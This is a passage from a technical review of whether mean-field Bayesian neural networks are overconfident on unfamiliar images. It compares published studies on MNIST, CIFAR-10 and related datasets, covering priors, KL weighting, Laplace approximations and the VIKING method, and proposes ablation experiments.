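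| It can separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones | AUROC against ambiguous familiar images only |
| Its uncertainty comes from disagreement between networks | Mutual information, with the same number of samples for each method |
| It remains reliable on altered images of trained classes | Accuracy and log loss on those images |

CIFAR-10H supplies labels from many people for each CIFAR-10 test image, so researchers can pick out ambiguous images, those on which people disagree. They can also check whether a classifier's probabilities for such an image match the proportions of people who chose each class.

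## What image experiments have found about mean-field networks

Image experiments have produced conflicting evidence about whether mean-field networks are overconfident. Louizos and Welling trained networks on MNIST digits, tested them on notMNIST letters, and described a mean-field network as overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues used the same two datasets, but their mean-field network was more uncertain about the letters than most of the other methods they compared. In later experiments with colour photographs, some mean-field networks were too uncertain even about images like those they were trained on.

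### Digits and letters

Louizos and Welling compared six versions of LeNet, a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Two of the six were mean-field networks, which differed in their priors. One had a standard Gaussian prior for each weight. The other had a log-uniform prior, which treats every order of magnitude of a weight as equally plausible and so piles up probability near zero. The table gives the test errors on MNIST and on a second task, which used five classes of CIFAR-10:

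| Method | Test error, MNIST | Test error, five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with weight decay | 0.6% | 24% |
| MC dropout | 0.5% | 16% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7% | 21% |
| Mean-field, Gaussian prior | 0.9% | 22% |
| Mean-field, log-uniform prior | 0.9% | 23% |
| Normalizing flow | 0.7% | 16% |

The ordinary network was the most overconfident on the letters. Its median entropy was almost zero, so it labelled about half the letters as digits with near certainty. MC dropout was in the middle, and the mean-field network with the log-uniform prior was overconfident. The normalizing flow, which allows dependence between weights, made the fewest low-entropy predictions.

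The flow also beat the mean-field network with the Gaussian prior, but Louizos and Welling say nothing more about that network's entropy on letters. They discuss overconfidence only for the network with the log-uniform prior. Both mean-field networks assumed independent weights, so independence alone can't explain why Louizos and Welling singled one out.

Ovadia and colleagues also used a LeNet, with 32 and 64 filters in its convolutional layers and 128 hidden units. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for the best log-likelihood on 10,000 held-out digits, averaged 300 samples per prediction, and repeated the training ten times. Their mean-field network had the lowest accuracy of the methods on ordinary test digits. But on the letters, its entropy was higher than that of most other methods, which had very low entropy and were confidently wrong. A fully connected network with two hidden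 layers of 200 units showed similar trends.

They also rotated and shifted the test digits. Under large shifts, the mean-field network had the best Brier score by a clear margin. (The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so lower is better.) Its high-confidence predictions were also the most accurate.

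But it also had the lowest confidence overall. Ovadia and colleagues report the results on letters as histograms rather than an AUROC, so it's hard to say how much of the extra entropy was a response to unfamiliar images and how much came from lower confidence on all images.

The two studies contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. Louizos and Welling preferred a normalizing flow to the mean-field network, and Ovadia and colleagues didn't test a flow. A mean-field network's predictions on letters could easily be less certain than those of an ordinary network or an ensemble and still be more certain than a flow's. The studies would contradict each other directly only if they ranked the same kind of mean-field network, with the same prior, differently against dropout or ensembles.

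### The pruning hypothesis

Louizos and Welling suspect that the log-uniform prior causes overconfidence by pruning the network. They count a weight as pruned if $\log\sigma^2 - \log\mu^2 \geq 5$, which means that its standard deviation is at least 12 times the size of its mean. These are the shares of pruned weights that they measured:

| Training images | First convolution | Second convolution | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer |
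|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62% | 95.2% | 99.5% | 93.3% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | 94.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92.7% |

The shares were measured, but their link to overconfidence is a hypothesis. The idea is that if training removes nearly every weight that isn't needed for the digits, too little random variation remains for the sampled networks to disagree about a letter. This pruning resembles the over-pruning that Trippe and Turner found with Gaussian priors, where optimizing the ELBO switches off hidden units. Louizos and Welling didn't test the hypothesis by preventing the pruning and measuring the entropy again.

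The CIFAR-10 results count somewhat against the hypothesis. Three of the log-uniform network's four layers were sparser than on MNIST, yet it was about as uncertain on unfamiliar photographs as the networks with Gaussian priors. If sparsity were the whole explanation, it should have been clearly more confident. But this network was larger, with 192 filters in each convolutional layer and 1,000 hidden units in the fully connected part, so even a very sparse layer may have kept enough random weights for its sampled predictions to disagree.

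A small regression experiment in the same paper fits the hypothesis better. The log-uniform network, trained on 20 points from a cubic curve, lost 95 percent of the weights in one layer and 44 percent in the other. Its error bars away from the data were worse than those of dropout at a fixed rate of 0.5.

A second group also found overconfidence with a log-uniform prior. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) compares Bayes by Backprop with variational dropout, which multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise and has this prior. The group trained LeNets on SVHN house numbers and used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs as unfamiliar images. They found that variational dropout was overconfident on the photographs, much like an ordinary network. Bayes by Backprop was moderately confident on the house numbers and didn't show the same problem. The two methods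 differ in the form of their noise as well as in their prior, so this comparison can't prove that the prior is responsible either.

### Photographs

For their second task, Louizos and Welling trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer) and held out the other five for the test. This is harder than telling letters from digits because all the photographs come from one collection and some held-out classes resemble trained ones. Some confidence that a truck is an automobile, for example, is understandable. With five classes, the maximum entropy is 1.61 nats.

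The ordinary network was again the most overconfident. Dropout and the ensemble had similar entropies on the hidden classes. The mean-field network with the Gaussian prior, the log-uniform network and the flow also had entropies similar to one another. Allowing dependence between weights therefore made little difference to entropy, although it reduced the test error from 22 to 16 percent. The flow had the better combination of accuracy and uncertainty, as Louizos and Welling say, but these results don't suggest that independence made the mean-field network overconfident.

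Louizos and Welling also altered the test photographs slightly to mislead the classifiers. All the methods tested, including both mean-field networks, were overconfident on the altered photographs. On MNIST, by contrast, the flow's entropy rose almost to the maximum as its accuracy collapsed. Louizos and Welling suggest that such alterations are harder to withstand on the photographs because they have a higher dimension, but they do not settle the question.

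Ovadia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the unfamiliar images. Temperature scaling produced the highest entropy. It is a non-Bayesian method that divides all the logits of an ordinary trained network by one constant, chosen on held-out images from the training source. This constant is unrelated to the posterior temperature. For example, if one logit is 8 and the other nine are 0, dividing the logits by 2 raises the entropy from 0.03 to 0.72 nats.

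Mutual information measures disagreement between networks, so it is zero for a single network, both before and after temperature scaling. The SVHN result therefore shows that a method can rank first on OOD entropy without representing any uncertainty about the weights. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on ordinary test photographs, but its calibration error grew considerably on corrupted ones.

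Corrupted photographs still have correct labels, which allows a firmer comparison. Ovadia and colleagues tested 80 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, with 16 types of corruption at five intensities. The table gives quartiles over those versions, so the first column describes fairly easy corruptions and the third describes severe ones:

| Method | Brier score, lower quartile | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile | Expected calibration error, median |
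|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 |
| MC dropout | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 |
| Mean-field | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 |
| Mean-field, last layer only | 0.246 | 0.431 | 0.732 | 0.135 |

The mean-field network was slightly worse than an ordinary network on easy corruptions and second only to the ensemble on severe ones. The pattern was much the same on MNIST, where it started with the lowest accuracy but held up best under large shifts. The version with random weights only in the last layer gained almost nothing, and it did worse than an ordinary network on SVHN. Random weights in the last layer can only act on features the earlier layers have computed. If those features make a house number look like a truck, most of the sampled networks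 will classify it as one.

### How much of the network was mean-field

The network behind the CIFAR-10 result was only partly mean-field, and it took a good deal of engineering. Ovadia and colleagues, who call variational inference for deep residual networks non-trivial, put random weights in only one linear layer of each residual branch. A branch of a ResNet-20 has two convolutional layers, so about half the convolutional weights were deterministic. The researchers also removed batch normalization, changed the activation function and tuned the initial values carefully. They set the prior standard deviations from the data, a technique called empirical Bayes.

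Fixed weights can't contribute to disagreement between sampled networks, which should make the network more confident than a full mean-field network, but they also make the training images easier to fit. The result is therefore evidence about a hybrid that worked, with some weights fixed and others random, and weaker evidence about the effect of treating weights as independent when all of them are random.

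Ovadia and colleagues describe mean-field networks as very promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but difficult to get to work on ImageNet, where the only mean-field version in their results has a Bayesian last layer. On a dataset of advertising clicks, the full mean-field network had a Brier score of 0.512 and a calibration error of 0.254, regardless of the shift. About a quarter of the examples in that dataset are clicks, so a network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would get almost exactly these scores. Extreme confidence can evidently come from failed training, and a richer family of distributions would not be the obvious remedy for that.

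### Underconfidence in larger networks

The experiments of *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* went wrong in the opposite direction when the authors moved from LeNet to AlexNet, a larger convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN and CIFAR-100. Bayes by Backprop and MC dropout were underconfident on the familiar photographs. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the authors saw the same behaviour. The accuracies on the familiar test images were:

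| Method | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.6% | 55.4% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 65.4% | 41.1% |
| MC dropout | 75.2% | 59.3% |
| Variational dropout | 77.3% | 56.8% |

The authors' explanation, again a hypothesis, is that the underconfident networks underfit the training images. Bayes by Backprop fits this explanation well, since it had the lowest accuracy in both experiments and trailed the ordinary network by 14 percentage points on CIFAR-100. MC dropout fits less obviously, because it was more accurate than the ordinary network, which was overconfident. But a network can underfit its training images and still do better on test images than one that memorised them, so training accuracy would be a better test of the explanation.

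High entropy on SVHN means little for a network that is also unsure of many familiar photographs.

### The weight on the KL term

One setting can produce both kinds of error in the same network. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, vary the factor $\eta$ on the KL term of the ELBO. The ordinary ELBO has $\eta = 1$. They study a network with one hidden layer of $J$ units whose output is the average over those units, trained on $N$ examples. The likelihood term adds up contributions from $N$ examples, and the KL term adds up contributions from $J$ units. If one grows much faster than the other, it dominates. Huix and colleagues therefore set

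$$\eta = \tau\,\frac{N}{J}$$

with a constant $\tau$. Dividing the whole objective by $N$ then leaves the average fit per example minus $\tau$ times the average divergence per unit, and neither grows with the size of the problem.

With the ordinary ELBO, $\tau$ equals $J/N$, so the pull towards the prior is stronger in a wider network. For 60,000 training images, $\tau$ is 0.002 with 128 hidden units and 0.02 with 1,200. Huix and colleagues prove that at $\eta = 1$ the best mean-field approximation converges to the prior as $J$ grows. Their result is related to the wide-network limit of Coker and colleagues, but also covers ReLU units and classification. Because their network's output is an average over hidden units, it shrinks to zero in that limit, and the class probabilities become equal on familiar and unfamiliar images alike.

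Their image experiments use a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/5 for each weight. They trained it five times at each of a range of KL weights and averaged 50 samples per prediction. On the test photographs, they found three regimes:

| Weight on the KL term | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High | Very high | Low |
| Intermediate | Starting to fall | Falling faster than accuracy | Higher |
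| Large | Low | Low | Low |

The middle row shows underconfidence, because confidence drops before accuracy does. A study with an intermediate weight would report an underconfident mean-field network, and one with a small weight a confident network. The calibration error is low at both ends, so a low value doesn't show whether a classifier is useful or has nearly returned to the prior.

The KL weight also affects unfamiliar inputs, and a single weight in a Gaussian model shows how. Let $\lambda$ be the precision that the data contribute to the weight when all the others are fixed, and let $v_0$ be its prior variance. Maximising the modified ELBO gives

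$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda/\eta + 1/v_0}$$

If the data strongly constrain the weight, its variance is roughly proportional to $\eta$. If they don't constrain it at all, $\lambda$ is zero and the variance stays at $v_0$ for any $\eta$. In the two-weight example, $v_0$ is 1.9 and $\lambda$ is 4.74, which gives the earlier variance of 0.19 at $\eta = 1$. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.1 reduces the variance to 0.021. The classifier's confidence on the unfamiliar input then rises from 90 to about 95 percent, the same as on the familiar input.

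Reducing the weight on the KL term is common practice, so some of the overconfidence in published results may come from the objective. Huix and colleagues warn that the fitted distribution no longer approximates the usual Bayesian posterior, and that its uncertainty should be interpreted cautiously. Overconfidence in a network trained with $\eta = 0.1$ is therefore poor evidence about how well independent Gaussians approximate the exact posterior.

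### Small training sets

Raina and Schmah tested Bayesian networks with few training images, a setting where uncertainty about the weights should be largest. They trained a LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They took their prior from Blundell and colleagues' Bayes by Backprop, a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, which suggests a mean-field posterior as well. Each prediction averages 500 samples. The comparison is with an ordinary LeNet-5, and the table gives the AUROC of the entropy for each:

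| Training digits | Accuracy, Bayesian | Accuracy, ordinary | AUROC on letters, Bayesian | AUROC on letters, ordinary | AUROC on clothing, Bayesian | AUROC on clothing, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92.6% | 84.2% | 0.857 | 0.542 | 0.831 | 0.524 |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 88.3% | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.846 | 0.680 |
| 5,000 | 97.9% | 97.0% | 0.932 | 0.825 | 0.942 | 0.793 |

The Bayesian network's entropy separated letters and clothing from digits much better than the ordinary network's at every training set size. With 5,000 training digits, an entropy threshold that catches 95 percent of the letters would also reject 26 percent of the digits for the Bayesian network and 61 percent for the ordinary one.

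Part of the gap at 500 digits may be due to poor training of the ordinary network, which was 8 percentage points less accurate. Its scores were also erratic. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, its AUROC was 0.145 with 500 digits, 0.858 with 1,000 and 0.717 with 5,000. An AUROC of 0.145 means the network was usually more certain about Omniglot characters than about digits. The comparison at 5,000 digits is more persuasive, because the accuracies differ by less than a percentage point and the Bayesian network keeps its advantage.

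The advantage nearly disappeared on photographs. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Raina and Schmah built the prior for a Bayesian ResNet-18 from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and compared the network with a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way from the same weights. Using entropy, the AUROC on SVHN was 0.911 for the Bayesian network and 0.908 for the ordinary one. On images of textures it was 0.969 and 0.959. Mutual information did far worse, with 0.790 on SVHN and 0.564 on textures. Mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree, so its weaker results suggest that most of the useful entropy was already present in each network.

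These results concern only the ranking of the entropies, so they don't refute the claim of overconfidence, which depends on their level. But they make it hard to argue that mean-field Bayesian networks don't respond to unfamiliar images.

### The studies side by side

The next table lists the settings that seem most likely to matter. Accuracy is for the Bayesian network on familiar test images, with the ordinary network's accuracy in brackets. A dash means the setting could not be determined.

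| Study and training images | Network | Prior | KL weight | Cap on standard deviation | Accuracy | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and Welling, MNIST | LeNet | Standard Gaussian | 1 | 0.5 | 99.1% (99.4%) | More low entropies on letters than the flow |
| Louizos and Welling, MNIST | LeNet | Log-uniform | 1 | None | 99.1% (99.4%) | Overconfident on letters |
| Louizos and Welling, five CIFAR-10 classes | Larger LeNet | Standard Gaussian | 1 | 0.4 | 78% (76%) | Less confident than the ordinary network on hidden classes, similar to the flow |
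| Ovadia and colleagues, MNIST | LeNet | – | – | None described | Lowest of all methods | Higher entropy on letters than most methods |
| Ovadia and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20, partly Bayesian | Gaussian, widths set from the data | – | None described | – | Lower entropy on SVHN than temperature scaling |
| *Structured Dropout Variational Inference*, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | – | – | – | 65.4% (69.6%) | Underconfident on familiar images |
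| Huix and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | Gaussian, variance 1/5 | Varied | – | Falls as the KL weight rises | Underconfident on familiar images at intermediate weights |
| Raina and Schmah, MNIST | LeNet-5 | Mixture of two Gaussians | – | – | 92.6–97.9% (84.2–97.0%) | Ranks unfamiliar images better, level not measured |

The only row with clear overconfidence on unfamiliar images has a log-uniform prior. No row with a Gaussian prior shows a mean-field network being more confident about unfamiliar images than an ordinary network. But this is a weak test, since the ordinary network is usually the most overconfident method in the comparison. None of these studies compares the mean-field network with HMC, so they can't show whether its entropy is too low or too high for the model.

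### What could explain the disagreement

The prior is the likeliest explanation for the overconfidence in the log-uniform network. For the Gaussian one, there are at least three other candidates.

The first is the cap on the standard deviations. Louizos and Welling limited them to 0.5 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR-10 whenever they ran images through a network with a Gaussian prior. They found that the cap helps training avoid bad local optima but introduces a small bias. The prior's standard deviation is 1, so a weight that the data don't constrain should keep a variance of 1, but the cap limits it to 0.25 on MNIST and 0.16 on CIFAR-10.

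Lowering the variance can raise confidence considerably. In the two-class example, a mean logit of 3 gave a confidence of 0.74 with a variance of 19.1, and it gives 0.85 with a quarter of that variance. If the cap also applied at test time, it would have lowered the entropy on letters for reasons unrelated to independence. But the cap applied to the flow too, so it can't explain why the flow did better than the mean-field network.

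Training may also have stopped before the variances reached their best values. Louizos and Welling started the log variances near $-9$, a standard deviation of about 0.011, and used the Adam optimiser with its default step size of 0.001. Adam moves a parameter by roughly one step size per update when the gradient keeps its sign. If a weight's best variance is 1, its log variance must rise by 9, which takes about 9,000 updates, or 15 passes through MNIST with batches of 100 images. Noise in the gradient would slow the rise further. A network that stops training earlier is overconfident because its variances are still small, even if larger variances would give a better ELBO.

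The third candidate is the KL weight and the tuning around it. Ovadia and colleagues chose their training settings by log-likelihood on familiar digits, which penalises confident errors on those digits and so could favour a more cautious network. But log-likelihood also rewards accuracy, and their mean-field network still had the worst accuracy on the test digits.

The number of samples is unlikely to explain why the two MNIST studies differ. Louizos and Welling averaged 100 samples and Ovadia and colleagues averaged 300, enough in both cases to make the expected shortfall in entropy negligible. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference either, because mean-field networks made the most errors in both studies.

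### An experiment to separate the causes

A LeNet trains quickly enough to test all of this directly. The baseline would be a mean-field LeNet on MNIST with a standard Gaussian prior, a KL weight of 1 and no cap, trained until the variances stop changing. Each further run would alter one setting:

| Change to the baseline | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Cap the standard deviations at 0.5 | Entropy falls on letters and barely changes on digits |
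| Start with tiny variances and stop after a few passes | Entropy on letters is low at first and rises with longer training |
| Reduce the KL weight to 0.1 | Entropy falls on letters, with equal or better accuracy on digits |
| Use a log-uniform prior | Entropy falls on letters and many weights disappear |
| Keep the Gaussian prior but delete as many weights as the log-uniform prior prunes | Entropy on letters falls by about the same amount |

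The last two runs are best interpreted together because only the deletion tests the pruning hypothesis separately from the prior. If entropy stays high after the deletion, the log-uniform prior must reduce it in some other way, such as by shrinking the variances of the remaining weights.

Every run should report the entropy and mutual information on both digits and letters, plus the log loss on digits, over several random starts.

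None of these runs isolates the effect of the independence assumption. That would require comparing the mean-field baseline with a posterior that allows correlations, using the same network, prior and KL weight, and preferably with HMC samples as well. Much of this work already exists for CIFAR-10. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with a prior variance of 1/5, and Huix and colleagues varied the KL weight for a mean-field ResNet-20 with the same prior variance. The setups don't match exactly, because Huix and colleagues used batch normalization and altered copies of the training images. Repeating their sweep in Izmailov and colleagues' setup, with SVHN as the unfamiliar images, would show whether a mean-field network at a KL weight of 1 is more or less certain than the posterior it approximates.

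## Whether richer approximations restore uncertainty

If assuming independent weights makes a mean-field network overconfident, a posterior that allows dependence between weights should raise predictive entropy on unfamiliar images and leave it low on familiar ones. A clean test would change only the posterior family. Few published comparisons do this, because a new family usually comes with a different prior, training procedure or accuracy.

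### Multipliers shared between weights

The multiplicative normalizing flow of Louizos and Welling is a small change to a mean-field network. In a fully connected layer, each input unit $i$ gets a random multiplier $z_i$, which scales the means of all the weights leaving that unit:

$$w_{ij} \mid z \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(z_i\, \mu_{ij},\; \sigma_{ij}^2)$$

A convolutional layer has one multiplier per filter. The weights are independent given the multipliers, but two weights that share a multiplier vary together. More generally, the covariance of two weights in a layer is the product of their means multiplied by the covariance of their multipliers.

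The multipliers get their own dependence from the flow, a chain of invertible transformations. It starts from independent random numbers, and each step does the following:

1. Choose about half of the multipliers at random and leave them unchanged.
2. Feed these to a small network, which computes a target $u$ and a factor $s$ between 0 and 1 for each of the others.
3. Replace each of the others by $s z + (1 - s) u$.

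After a step of the flow, some multipliers depend on others, possibly nonlinearly. Louizos and Welling used two steps. Applying a flow directly to the weights would have taken a lot of computation, since a 100 by 100 layer has 10,000 weights but only 100 multipliers.

In the classifier version of the two-weight example, where both weights have a mean of 2.12, the flow can reproduce the correlation between them. If the multipliers are $1 + t$ and $1 - t$, where $t$ has mean 0 and variance 0.2, and each weight has an independent variance of 0.1, then each weight has a total variance of 1 and their covariance is $-0.9$, as in the exact posterior. But if a weight's mean is zero, its multiplier has no effect, so the flow can't correlate it with any other weight.

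Training needs one more approximation because the density of the weights, averaged over all possible multipliers, has no closed form. Louizos and Welling therefore add an auxiliary distribution that approximates the distribution of the multipliers given the weights. The resulting bound is looser than the ELBO for the same posterior, but they argue that the more flexible posterior can offset this looseness.

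The flow made fewer low-entropy predictions on notMNIST letters than the mean-field network with the same Gaussian prior, but had similar entropy on the hidden CIFAR-10 classes. It was also more accurate on both tasks, so a poor fit doesn't explain its higher entropy on letters. Only the notMNIST result therefore supports the prediction that richer approximations restore uncertainty.

A more flexible posterior doesn't always increase uncertainty. Dropout is a limiting case of this scheme, with multipliers that are 0 or 1 and no other noise. When Louizos and Welling learned the dropout rate during training in their cubic-curve regression, dropout's uncertainty estimates became more overfitted than those of any other method they plotted.

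### Full covariance in small networks

In a small regression network, researchers can allow a correlation between every pair of weights. Foong and colleagues did this in their work on in-between uncertainty, keeping the ELBO and the standard Gaussian prior. For the Naval data, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units has 801 weights and biases. The mean-field posterior needs 1,602 numbers, and the Gaussian with all correlations needs 322,002.

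They also tested the linearised Laplace approximation. It begins with ordinary training, which finds the most probable weights $\hat w$. It then replaces the network by its tangent at that point:

$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \hat w) + g(x)^\top (w - \hat w)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights, so it is Bayesian linear regression with $g(x)$ in place of the input. For noise variance $\nu$ and prior variance $v_0$, the posterior covariance and the predictive variance are

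$$\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{\nu}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g(x_n)\, g(x_n)^\top + \frac{1}{v_0} I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb{V}[f(x)] = g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x)$$

In the two-weight example the model is already linear, so the result is exact. For a neural network, the method runs one backward pass per training example and inverts a matrix with one row per weight. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of weights. A small ResNet with 272,378 weights would have about 37 billion distinct entries in $\Sigma$.

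A third method uses the same Laplace covariance but makes predictions by sampling weights for the original network instead of its linear approximation. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test point (higher is better) for networks with 50 tanh units. It includes results on random splits and on gap splits, which hold out the middle third of the data along one input for testing.

| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
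|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single setting of the weights | −1.12 | −104.5 | 5.48 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field | −0.82 | −100.2 | 5.79 | −385.3 |
| Full-covariance variational | −1.76 | −9.2 | 3.37 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.1 | 3.19 | 2.2 |

On Naval, a log-likelihood of −385 means typical errors in the gap were about 28 times the predicted standard deviation. Allowing correlations removed this failure. The Energy results point the same way but are much less certain, because the mean-field average has a standard error of 59.

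The full-covariance network did worse than mean-field on the random splits, which Foong and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties. Some of its advantage in the gap may therefore come from being less confident everywhere. The linearised Laplace approximation did not have this weakness, but it still lost 22 nats per point between the two Naval splits, so it reduced the overconfidence there without eliminating it.

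Another experiment by Foong and colleagues better isolates the effect of assuming independence. They trained the first layer of a ReLU network in the ordinary way and fixed it, then fitted two posteriors over the output weights to two separated clusters of points. Exact Bayesian linear regression, which keeps the correlations, gave extra variance between the clusters, but the mean-field posterior did not. The first layer was deterministic in both cases, so the extra variance came from dependence between the output weights.

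### Why Laplace predictions need the tangent

Sampled Laplace fitted the one-dimensional task so badly that its error bars would have filled the whole figure. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) explain why in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. An exact Laplace approximation uses second derivatives of the network, which take too much computation, so most researchers drop them. The resulting covariance is that of the tangent model, so Immer and colleagues conclude that predictions should come from the tangent model too.

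A two-class model whose logit is $5\tanh(wx + b)$ illustrates the problem. The exact posterior is skewed, but the Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and extends into regions where the exact posterior has almost no probability. Some weights drawn from those regions give extremely wrong predictions. When the logit was replaced by its tangent, predictions from the same Gaussian closely resembled those of HMC.

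To put numbers on this, fix $b$ at 0 and suppose that the Laplace approximation gives $w$ a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. About 16 percent of the sampled values of $w$ are negative, and these reverse the classification of every input. At the familiar input $x = 1$, the two ways of predicting give:

| Prediction at $x = 1$ | Confidence | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled weights in the original network | 0.83 | 0.45 |
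| Sampled weights in the tangent model | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The original network would also have high entropy on unfamiliar inputs, so a histogram of OOD entropies alone would make it look good. Linearisation lowers the entropy where the data justify confidence.

Immer and colleagues report that tangent predictions beat sampled ones by a wide margin on several classification datasets, matched or beat mean-field networks, and also worked for OOD detection. For larger networks they use covariances that are easier to compute. One version keeps correlations within each layer, while another keeps only the diagonal. The diagonal version assumes the weights are independent, as mean-field does, so a Laplace approximation isn't automatically richer than mean-field.

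### A limit on confidence far from the data

A Gaussian posterior also restrains the growth of confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for a single ReLU network. Scale an input by a growing factor $\alpha$. In the tangent model, both the mean logit and its standard deviation eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$, at rates $m$ and $s$. By MacKay's approximation, the confidence for two classes tends to

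$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-|m| \,/\, (s\sqrt{\pi/8})\big)}$$

which is below 1 whenever $s$ is positive. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig published a bound of this kind in 2020, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*.

Confidence also has a limit under mean-field Gaussians, but the limit can be too high to matter. In the two-weight classifier, scaling the input $(1, 0)$ gives $m = 2.12$. The exact posterior has $s = 1$, so its confidence levels off at 0.967. The mean-field approximation has $s = 0.44$ and levels off at 0.9996. Dependence between weights lowers the limit here. However, the existence of a limit is little guide to confidence on an actual letter, because the letter's pixel values stay within the usual range.

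### VIKING: separate variances for informed and uninformed directions

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, scale up the idea that training data constrain some combinations of weights and leave others free. Their posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights with only two variances. One, $\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2$, applies to directions in weight space that change the loss on the training examples. The other, $\sigma_{\mathrm{ker}}^2$, applies to directions that leave the loss on every training example unchanged, at least for small steps. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto the unconstrained directions, the covariance is

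$$\Sigma = \sigma_{\mathrm{ker}}^2\, P + \sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2\, (I - P)$$

In the two-weight example, the unconstrained direction is $(1, -1)$. Setting $\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_{\mathrm{ker}}^2 = 1.9$ gives the exact posterior, which mean-field inference can't match.

Large networks have many unconstrained directions. Fadel and colleagues' small ResNet has 272,378 weights and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which leaves at least 222,378 such directions. Their LeNet has 44,426 weights, fewer than the number of training images in MNIST, so some directions that appear unconstrained may be so only for the batches the algorithm used recently.

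The matrix $P$ is far too large to store, but drawing a sample only requires multiplying it by a vector:

1. Draw a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight.
2. Remove the part that would change the loss on the training examples. What remains is the unconstrained part.
3. Multiply the removed part by $\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}$ and the unconstrained part by $\sigma_{\mathrm{ker}}$.
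4. Add both to the trained weights.

The second step is a least-squares problem, which Fadel and colleagues solve with ten iterations of the conjugate gradient method. They work through the training data in batches and carry the vector from one batch to the next. They mix in fresh noise at each update because the trained weights change in the meantime. Without that noise, the network soon reached the highest training accuracy of the versions they tried, but it generalised worse.

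### VIKING's results on unfamiliar images

The mean-field baseline was IVON, which fits independent Gaussians with a Newton-like optimiser. Fadel and colleagues scored each image by the variance of its class probabilities across sampled networks, taking the class with the largest variance. These are the AUROCs:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | VIKING | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.972 | 0.948 |
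| MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.965 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.913 | 0.918 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.898 | 0.801 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.926 | 0.867 |
| Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | 0.830 | 0.739 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.714 |

The networks trained on Fashion-MNIST give the most persuasive evidence. VIKING and IVON had nearly equal accuracy (90.0 and 89.7 percent) and mean confidence (0.928 and 0.926) on familiar clothing images, but VIKING was much better at separating all three unfamiliar datasets from them. Differences in accuracy or overall confidence are therefore unlikely to explain VIKING's advantage.

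On CIFAR-10, VIKING was also more accurate, at 87.7 percent against IVON's 83.5 percent. On the familiar images, IVON's mean confidence was 0.763, well below its accuracy, while VIKING's was 0.893, slightly above its accuracy. Part of VIKING's advantage may therefore come from removing excess uncertainty on familiar images. That would fit Odgers and colleagues' analysis, in which mean-field variance is too high where the data lie and too low elsewhere. Fadel and colleagues also found that IVON learned nearly the same variance for every weight, so it hardly distinguished informed from uninformed directions.

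These results don't directly test the claim about entropy, because the score measures disagreement and AUROC measures only how that score ranks images. VIKING's AUROC could have improved without the model being less confident about any unfamiliar image.

VIKING and IVON differ in more than their posteriors. In directions that don't affect the fit, the ELBO is highest when the posterior variance equals the prior variance, so Fadel and colleagues set the two equal and adjust the shared value during training. They also multiply the KL term by 0.00001 or 0.000001 in these experiments and begin with 20 or 50 epochs of ordinary training. IVON had none of these features. An informative control would keep VIKING's training procedure but force its two posterior variances to be equal, which would give independent weights with a common variance.

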